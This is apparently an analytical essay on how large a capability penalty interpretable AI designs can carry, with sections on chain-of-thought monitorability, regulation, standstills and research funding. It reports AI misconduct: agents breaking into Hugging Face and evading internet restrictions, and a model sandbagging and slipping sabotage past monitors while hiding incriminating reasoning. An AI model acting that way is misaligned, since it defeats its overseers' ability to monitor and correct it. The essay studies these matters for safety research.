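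Even these figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A measured lag of four months would then be closer to eight, which corresponds to a multiplier of about 6.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open model that attracted wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. They think newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. On this account, open models became useful once they reached a certain absolute level of capability, even though they still lagged behind closed models. This is a judgement about what the models can do, and without market shares it can't show how many customers have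 accepted the lag.

Closed developers also sell weaker models alongside their best ones. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 mini 12 days after GPT-5.4. The smaller model scores 148.7 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 156.1 for GPT-5.4, a gap equal to about six months of frontier progress. OpenAI evidently expected some customers to prefer a smaller, cheaper model to its best one.

Both cases are evidence that buyers will accept some loss of capability. They are weaker evidence about interpretable models, because buyers get something in return for the lag. An open-weight model is often cheap, and a company can adapt it or run it on its own computers without sending data to anyone. A weight-sparse model would be less capable and also cost more to run. A model with a concept module has a better chance of finding buyers, if its penalty stays small at scale and customers value the labels.

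Open-weight models don't rebut the race argument either. They are as opaque as closed models, and their popularity hasn't stopped anyone from training a more capable system.

### Delays after incidents

Developers have given up some time for safety. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI said in its own account that many workloads for its new Astra models would stay paused until they met a stricter security standard, and that safety and alignment work would move to the new systems first.

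OpenAI paused more training in September after an agent got around restrictions on internet access. It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These penalties were real but small compared with those of interpretable designs. At 15x growth a year, stopping all training for two weeks is equivalent to a multiplier of 1.1, and a two-month delay to about 1.6. By late November, the safety tests described in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) already included a successor called GPT-6.2 Astra.

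A delay is also temporary, whereas an architectural penalty applies to every later model. And OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix the faults it had already seen. Another break-in could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits, and an agent that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. The pauses show that a leading developer will lose weeks to fix a known problem, but not that it would accept a permanently weaker model so that people could find problems nobody has seen yet.

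Anthropic's conduct supports the parity argument more directly. In February 2026, it dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). As with Hubinger's training criterion, only a developer in the lead can then accept a capability penalty.

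A frontier developer has accepted at least one lasting overhead in advance. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it monitors every use of the model that involves tools, such as running code or browsing the web, "with significant compute cost". It gives no percentage, so readers can't compare this overhead with Leike's 10%. The monitoring doesn't reduce the model's abilities, though, and OpenAI may be more willing to use extra computation to monitor a capable model than to give up some of the capability.

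### What readable reasoning costs

Among frontier models, the closest example of a capability penalty accepted for transparency involves chains of thought, the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes in ordinary language before it answers. Another model can read these steps for signs of misbehaviour, but they show much less than a traced circuit would because they don't record everything the network computes. This transparency has also required little sacrifice in capability, since developers introduced written reasoning to make models more capable and the ability to monitor it was a side benefit.

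Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called this a "fragile" opportunity. A few months later, OpenAI researchers measured part of what it would cost to preserve. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, define monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict some property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Their score is:

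monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because its true negative rate is 0. Random guessing scores 0.25, and a monitor that catches 90% of cheating but flags 5% of honest work scores about 0.86.

Researchers trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, then compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. The large model can do more of its reasoning inside the network, where nobody can read it. Using the small model requires more inference compute and means accepting slightly less capability, a penalty the researchers call a "monitorability tax".

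Suppose the small model has a quarter of the weights and so needs roughly a quarter of the compute for each token. If it has to generate eight times as many tokens, it uses twice the compute overall, a tax of 100% in Leike's unit. Customers would probably also wait longer for answers, a delay that OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) leaves out of the comparison. The researchers trained each model only once and measured capability only in mathematics, science and coding, so the trade-off between model size and number of tokens could be different in other domains.

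When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it therefore already knew of a trade-off that could increase monitorability, yet Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past the monitors. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's finding that Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's "across most output token lengths". Letting Astra reason for longer would therefore not make it as easy to monitor as Sol writing the same amount.

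Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. In an ordinary transformer, each token passes once through all the layers, and the model extends its reasoning by writing another token and reading it back. Part of Astra's network instead uses recurrent depth, or looping. The output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times before the model writes a token, so some of the reasoning never becomes text. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. By those figures, a developer who refused to use looping would need 2 to 10 times as much compute for the same performance.

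OpenAI doesn't seem to have taken all of that saving. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and other researchers said they had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, the company has accepted a penalty of unknown size in exchange for transparency. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Kokotajlo replied with the race argument that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", other developers might.

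A later study suggests that developers will have to accept a larger penalty with each generation of models to keep reasoning equally easy to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better text prediction and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more intelligent.

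The benefit of this spending is also uncertain. Guan and colleagues found that monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions. But Exame describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to flag violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. Two models from the same family may share blind spots, or the written reasoning may have made bad actions look sensible. OpenAI's technical report on the test doesn't say how many cases the comparison included or why the monitor got worse, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure it.

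Outsiders can't yet tell how much capability developers gain by giving up readable reasoning. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report "opaque serial depth", roughly the longest sequence of steps a model can compute without writing anything people can read. The reports would cover every general model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Outside evaluators could verify the figures by interviewing employees, so companies wouldn't have to hand over their designs.

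Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control untrusted AI systems, suggests comparing a model's overall score on the Epoch index with its score when it can't write out its reasoning. Suppose that in the past, every 4 points of overall progress came with 3 points of progress without written reasoning. A new architecture that added 4 points overall and 8 without written reasoning would have increased hidden reasoning far more than the trend predicts. The proposal would also have companies publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability, but it sets no limit on that trade.

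### Laws that require reasons

A law can make buyers and developers accept a penalty by imposing it on all of them at once. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are refused credit to the specific reasons. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders can find those reasons in more than one way. For instance, they can name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just qualified.

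Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for existing debt, while people who only just qualified average 50 and 40. Payment history is 30 points short and debt only 10, so the lender lists payment history first among its reasons for refusal. With a scorecard that simply adds up points, the lender can read these reasons directly from the calculation. In an opaque model, the effect of debt may depend on income, age of the account and other factors. The lender then has to estimate each factor's contribution with a separate method, and two reasonable methods can rank the factors differently.

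The rule therefore gives interpretable models an advantage but doesn't require them. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone, which makes it easier to comply by using an opaque model and explaining its decisions afterwards. FICO's 2018 competition to explain opaque credit models suggests that the industry still found this approach attractive after four decades under the law, although the success of Rudin's interpretable entry suggests that lenders didn't need it.

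The European Union's AI Act comes closer to regulating design. Developers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, must make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. They must also design the systems so that people can oversee them. But the Act doesn't require the model's internal workings to be readable, so a developer could try to comply with an opaque model, good documentation and an explanation tool.

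There is little evidence yet of how regulators will interpret these duties. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Some legal scholars want stricter rules. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability". A rule that strict would change the competitiveness threshold, because interpretable models would no longer have to compete with systems that were illegal to use.

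### What a standstill would change

Developers could also change the threshold by agreeing to slow down. If the frontier stood still for a year while interpretable designs kept improving at 15x, they could make up a 15x penalty. More generally, if interpretable systems improve by a factor of g_i a year and the frontier by g_f, then over T years they make up a penalty of:

(g_i / g_f)^T

Dario Amodei has called for "an extra year or two". Two years at a complete standstill would offset a penalty of 225x. That covers the lower end of the range that Gao and colleagues report for weight-sparse models, but offsetting 1,000x would take about 31 months.

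Those figures are generous because the 15x includes a fivefold annual increase in training compute. If interpretable designs improved only through better software, at 3x a year, they would make up 9x in two years, and making up a 100x penalty would take more than four years. They would also catch up more slowly if frontier progress slowed rather than stopped. Amodei's published plan calls for "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). If frontier growth fell from 15x to 5x a year while interpretable designs continued to improve at 15x, they would gain only 3x a year on the frontier.

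The gains could also disappear when the standstill ended, because developers of opaque models would probably keep inventing better methods and buying chips during it. If they used a year's worth of both as soon as the limit lifted, the frontier would jump by 15x and the old lag would return. Interpretable systems would keep their gains only if researchers had used the time to reduce the multiplier, or if opaque systems stayed under the limit for longer.

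In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a ceiling based partly on log-perplexity, the next-token loss used in scaling laws. The limit would hold until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives OpenAI's figures of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began solving long-standing mathematical problems. Pachocki expects further major capabilities to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7. He acknowledged that publishing these numbers helps OpenAI's competitors.

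An interpretable design could reach a ceiling more easily than it could keep up with a moving frontier. A system with a 100x penalty would reach the ceiling about 20 months after the best opaque models, and would then match them on this measure for as long as the ceiling held.

Perplexity is an imperfect basis for such a rule. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable through reasoning and other later training. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's loss would have missed most of that progress. Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable, an objection that PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* attributes to Microsoft's AI chief.

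Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports common limits. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that he linked them to the White House Accord, a voluntary safety agreement that six technology companies signed in September. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when it would start, and The Vanguard USA found no sign that any other developer had agreed.

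If an eventual agreement exempted models that people could already understand and monitor from its capability ceiling, developers would have a commercial reason to build such models even at a large penalty, because opaque rivals would have to wait. An interpretable model could catch up with those rivals but never overtake them if the ceiling applied to every model.

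## Which scaling results should move research funding

Research funders must choose which interpretable designs to support before anyone has built them at a useful scale. A new scaling result should change that choice only if it moves a design across the competitiveness threshold for the role the funder has in mind. The table shows what this means for each of the four roles.

| Role | Largest affordable penalty | Raise funding if | Lower funding if | Looks relevant but isn't |
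|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier replacement | About 10% more inference compute, and a training multiplier that the developer's lead can cover | The penalty stays small and constant up to near-frontier scale | The multiplier grows with scale | A very large multiplier shrinks but stays far above the limit |
| Checker | For a monitor, a drop in catch rate no bigger than people's extra distrust of the opaque alternative; for a proof checker, almost any | It catches a stronger system as often as an opaque monitor of the same cost | Stronger systems learn to evade it faster than new versions improve | A higher score on tests of general knowledge |
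| Narrow component | Fewer extra errors than inspection prevents | Inspectors find planted faults that testing missed | Explaining an opaque model afterwards reveals the same faults | A wider gap to frontier models on unrelated tasks |
| Research model | 100x to 1,000x, if the model shows the behaviour and the budget covers it | Its circuits correctly predict how dense models fail | Methods for dense models give the same answers for less money | A gap in loss compared with the current frontier |

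The 10% in the first row is Leike's guess about a competitive market. A funder who expects governments to restrict opaque systems could reasonably allow a much larger penalty.

### Three imagined results

The next table shows how much three hypothetical results should change funding for each role.

| Role | Concept module's small penalty confirmed at scale | Weight-sparse penalty falls to 10x | Interpretable monitor equals an opaque one |
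|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier replacement | Large increase | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Checker | Small increase | Moderate increase | Large increase |
| Narrow component | Small increase | Moderate increase | Small increase |
| Research model | Almost no change | Large increase | Almost no change |

For the first result, suppose an independent team uses 100 times Steerling-8B's compute to train matched models with and without a concept module. The team then trains both to reason at length and finds that the module still has a constant multiplier of about 1.4x. That is a lag of six weeks, which a leading developer could absorb. The module should also add little to the compute needed for each answer. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* estimates that a module of the same design would contain less than 1% of the weights at frontier scale, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

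Someone who demands parity should then spend much more on concept modules, because the result would resolve serious concerns that the penalty grows with scale and during later training. Most of the new money should go towards labels that describe more than topics, since the penalty would no longer be the main obstacle. The result would matter much less to someone who wants a research model, because the rest of the network stays opaque however small the module's penalty is.

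If engineers cut the penalty for weight-sparse models from between 100x and 1,000x to 10x, a frontier replacement built this way would still be about ten months behind. If the 10x penalty also applied to inference, the tax would be 900% in Leike's unit, or 90 times his limit. The improvement would show that the penalty can be reduced, but it would otherwise give someone who demands parity little reason to change their plans.

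The same result would be very valuable for a research model. Each training dollar would go 10 to 100 times further, so researchers with a fixed budget could study a model 10 to 20 months closer to the frontier. A GPT-3-level model would cost between a tenth and a hundredth of the earlier estimates. The funder should also spend more on analysis, because researchers would still need about a day to interpret each circuit by hand.

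If the engineers lower the penalty to 10x with faster software for skipping zeros, the circuits would stay as small as before. Keeping more nonzero weights instead would probably make the circuits larger and therefore less interpretable.

A weight-sparse monitor could also be good enough with a 10x penalty. In one of the earlier monitoring examples, the largest acceptable multiplier was 19, so a 10x penalty would be acceptable but a 100x penalty would not.

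In the third case, an interpretable monitor and an opaque one cost the same, raise equally many false alarms and catch the same share of a stronger system's faults. The interpretable monitor therefore has no penalty, and a developer should prefer it if it is even slightly more trustworthy. A funder should pay for tests of whether it is, such as the one proposed earlier, which plants hidden faults in both monitors. This result would not sway someone persuaded by the race argument, because developers would still be building opaque systems for the monitor to watch.

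### When an experiment is worth paying for

An experiment is worth funding only if at least one possible result would change how the funder spends the rest of the budget.

In an invented example, a funder has one large grant for either weight-sparse research models or reverse-engineering dense models. The funder values the reverse-engineering work at $10 million. The research models would be worth $20 million if their lessons transfer to dense models and $2 million if they don't, and the funder thinks the chance of transfer is 30%. The expected value of the research models is 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = $7.4 million, so the funder chooses reverse-engineering.

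A smaller experiment could test for transfer first. If it were always right, it would have a 30% chance of leading the funder to switch and gain $10 million, so it would be worth up to $3 million. A less reliable experiment would be worth less. The funder should switch only if a positive result raises the chance of transfer above 44.4%, where both options have the same expected value.

| How often the experiment is right | Chance of transfer after a positive result | Most the experiment is worth |
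|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $3.0 million |
| 90% | 79% | $2.1 million |
| 80% | 63% | $1.3 million |
| 65% | 44.3% | Nothing |

The experiment in the last row raises the chance of transfer by about half, but the funder would choose reverse-engineering regardless of the result. Even a perfect experiment would be worth nothing to a funder who demands parity and values the research models at only $5 million if their lessons transfer.

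Some funders already ask applicants for part of this calculation. Granted AI (2026), a grant-listing site, reproduces common reasons why proposals to a Schmidt Sciences programme on trustworthy AI are uncompetitive, including failure to say what would happen if the project succeeded and what people would learn if it didn't.

The calculation works best when the funder can list the possible results in advance, which is difficult for basic research. Commenters discussed this problem in response to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda. One argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, and that asking researchers for such predictions steers them away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

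A funder can allow for both views by reserving some money for open-ended research. Large scaling runs are a poor use of that reserve because they are expensive and their possible results are fairly easy to list.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Nanda's team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now favours what it calls pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

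Nanda and colleagues give an example from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on an existing set of tests, but only because it had become much better at recognising them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition by subtracting a pattern from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They found the best pattern by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders, which took years to develop, did no better.

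The team had itself spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It judged them by how accurately they could reconstruct a network's activations from a few features. The scores improved, but it was unclear what an improvement meant. Practical tasks were more informative. For instance, the team had predicted that a classifier built on these features would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false. A funder could make the same mistake with interpretable designs by rewarding a smaller capability penalty without asking what people can do with the model.

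Nanda's team sees "no signs" that inherently interpretable techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models. Leo Gao, who defends the more ambitious approach in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, accepts that weight-sparse training can't itself scale to the frontier. The two sides therefore broadly agree about the penalty but disagree about whether a model that will never reach the frontier is worth studying.

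Gao thinks it is, because future AI systems will probably be very different from today's, and if nobody knows why a safety method works, nobody can tell when it will stop working. He also points to progress since 2022, when researchers traced a circuit in an ordinary model that contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because his team trained new models to be readable.

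A commenter on Gao's post added that simple methods may fail once developers rely on them. For example, if developers train a model against a signal of deception, the model may learn to hide the signal. Someone who understood what caused the deception might be able to remove the deception itself.

How much to spend on each approach depends partly on how soon the results have to be useful. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the next two to five years. A funder with the same priorities should be wary of a research model if researchers are unlikely to learn much from it before then. But the team also calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and wants to judge it by its results on practical tasks. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit passed a small test of this kind when it revealed a weakness in dense models.

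The field is small enough for a few grants to affect the balance. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability.

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both posts, proposes avoiding the choice by training AI assistants to interpret other models. In one version, an encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers people's questions about the model using only that list. Developers can improve the assistant with more data and compute without changing the model it explains.

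This would replace the capability penalty with the cost of the assistant. If a developer spent an extra 10% of a model's training budget on an assistant, the project would cost 1.1 times as much and the model would be just as capable. An interpretable design with a multiplier above 1.1 would then need an advantage the assistant lacked, such as an explanation that doesn't depend on trusting another opaque network.

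The company Goodfire wants to use interpretability to control what a model learns. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in pirate talk. Normally, the model would get better at maths and start talking like a pirate. Goodfire breaks each training update into labelled parts so that developers can keep the maths and leave out the pirate talk.

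Because these tools run during training, Goodfire says each has to "pay for itself in FLOPs". That is stricter than requiring parity in training compute, which a tool could meet by breaking even. Goodfire is better placed to meet the stricter standard than a developer of weight-sparse models, because its tools don't restrict how the finished model computes. But the company describes its methods as early, and it would still have to interpret the model accurately enough to label the updates.

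### What a convincing scaling study needs

A study meant to redirect millions of dollars should start with matched pairs of models, one interpretable and one ordinary, trained on the same text with the same compute. The interpretable model's budget should include preparing its labels. For Steerling-8B, for example, the developers built a system called Atlas that extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into the model's concept library and labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

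For example, a labelling model with a billion weights would need roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP to read a trillion tokens, or about 3% of Steerling-8B's training compute. One with 8 billion weights would need about 21%. A developer can reuse the labels for later models, so the study should report labelling compute both with and without reuse.

The researchers also need pairs at several scales, spread widely enough to reveal a growing penalty. Suppose the multiplier is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.05. The largest budget in the wider of Guide Labs' sweeps is 31 times the smallest, so the multiplier would rise by only 19% across that sweep, which is easy to miss. The next table shows how much it would rise between the sweep's largest budget and three larger ones. The costs assume the same chip price and speed as the estimates for an interpretable GPT-3, and cover one training run for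 each model.

| Compute for each model | Cost of a matched pair | Rise in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Steerling-8B | $0.2 million | 32% |
| 10 times Steerling-8B | $2.1 million | 48% |
| 100 times Steerling-8B | $21 million | 66% |

The first pair would be good value for money, and nobody has published it. The third pair costs ten times as much as the second and would make a growing penalty only somewhat easier to detect. A funder should pay for it only if the smaller pairs leave the answer close to a threshold, or if the behaviour being tested appears only at that scale.

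The study should compare the models again after instruction tuning and reasoning training, because Steerling-8B was further behind its peers after tuning than before. It should also include long tasks in which the models use tools. Nanda's team reports that most existing interpretability techniques struggle with large models, long chains of thought and AI agents, which are now the most important cases for safety.

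Researchers then need a measure of interpretability that neither model was trained to satisfy. Goodfire suggests using one set of interpretability tools during training and another for testing. The testing tools can be slower and more thorough, since developers need them only occasionally. But if both sets are based on the same assumption about how networks represent information, they may miss the same things.

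Hidden goals would make a good test of whether interpretable models are easier to inspect. In an experiment that Nanda's team describes, researchers trained a secret goal into a model, and others who didn't know the goal tried to discover it. A scaling study could train the same goal into an interpretable model and its conventional counterpart, then compare how often inspectors find it in a fixed time. If inspectors did no better with the interpretable model, even a tiny capability penalty would be hard to justify on safety grounds.

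The researchers should also choose at random which parts of the model to explain. Gao says that randomly selected neurons and connections in weight-sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits his team published. He adds that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest measures of interpretability his field has devised. Researchers can use weaker measures, but they should report which stricter ones the model failed.

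Finally, a team with no stake in the design should repeat the main comparison, because replication can expose flaws in a method, as Drori's replication did with pruning. The original developers can make replication much cheaper by releasing their models, training code and labels.

### What funders ask for

The most explicit criteria for interpretable designs come from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research and closed to applications that April. The funder told applicants that more transparent architectures "don't have to be competitive with the main paradigm".

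Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), a guide to the 21 research areas in its request for proposals on technical AI safety, sets a minimum capability. Applicants should plan to build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights. GPT-3 has 2,500 times as many. Analysing how much harder it would be to reach frontier capability is optional, but applicants must investigate whether the new model is more interpretable than existing ones. Rewriting part of a network in words or logic isn't enough, because people can describe a matrix multiplication in words too.

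These criteria fit the research-model role well because they set an absolute level of capability, regardless of the gap to the frontier. But that level is low. A model like Pythia-70m is useful for learning whether a design works with ordinary language, but it is far too weak for studying how capable systems deceive people.

Open Philanthropy nevertheless discouraged applications in this area, saying that the topic had attracted interest "out of proportion to its tractability" and that its own staff might be unable to recognise the useful proposals. By that account, it worried more about tractability and judging proposals than about a large capability penalty. A result that helped funders tell good designs from bad ones, such as a reliable test with hidden goals, might therefore increase funding more than a smaller penalty would.

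Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, judges interpretability by what it achieves. Its 2026 pilot programme offered $300,000 to $1 million a project for methods that detect deception in language models or make the models more truthful. Successful tools had to outperform methods that don't need access to a model's weights. Schmidt Sciences also welcomed evidence that ordinary training consistently works better than interpretability, and said that meaningful progress might lead to a much larger investment.

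Work that only reduced the capability penalty of weight-sparse models wouldn't have qualified for that programme, because it excluded methods with no clear application to deception. An interpretable monitor that only matched an opaque one might not have qualified either. That standard is stricter than the checker role requires, since matching the opaque monitor is enough if the interpretable one is more trustworthy. Funders who want better monitors should consider giving credit for that trustworthiness if applicants can demonstrate it.

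Schmidt Sciences has also supported work on checkers more directly. Its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project to build a guardrail for frontier models as a step towards a cautious Scientist AI. In Britain, ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme tests how secure its grantees' software is, not how it compares with the frontier.

Grant size limits what these funders can learn about scaling. Open Philanthropy's grants were typically between $50,000 and $5 million, and the larger tier of the trustworthy AI programme from Schmidt Sciences (2026) was $1 million to $5 million. A $5 million grant would pay for a matched pair at 10 times Steerling-8B's compute and leave money for analysis, but it would not cover a pair at 100 times. Several funders would have to share the cost of the larger pair, or a frontier developer would have to train it.

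Governments could pay for some of this. In March 2025, Bau, McGrath and colleagues advised the US government on its AI Action Plan in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*. They asked for sustained research funding, a federal working group on standards and dedicated computing resources for interpretability. They also wanted developers to let outside researchers study the internal computations of proprietary models without copying the weights. That access would help researchers check whether findings from a small interpretable model hold in frontier models.

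None of this advice sets a maximum capability penalty for interpretable designs, whether it comes from Bau and colleagues, Open Philanthropy's criteria for transparent architectures, or Schmidt Sciences' interpretability call. Coefficient Giving could set one in a future call. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, which describes a training placement with the funder, lists drafting part of such a call as a possible task. The funder could ask applicants which role their design is for and how large a penalty would make them abandon it.
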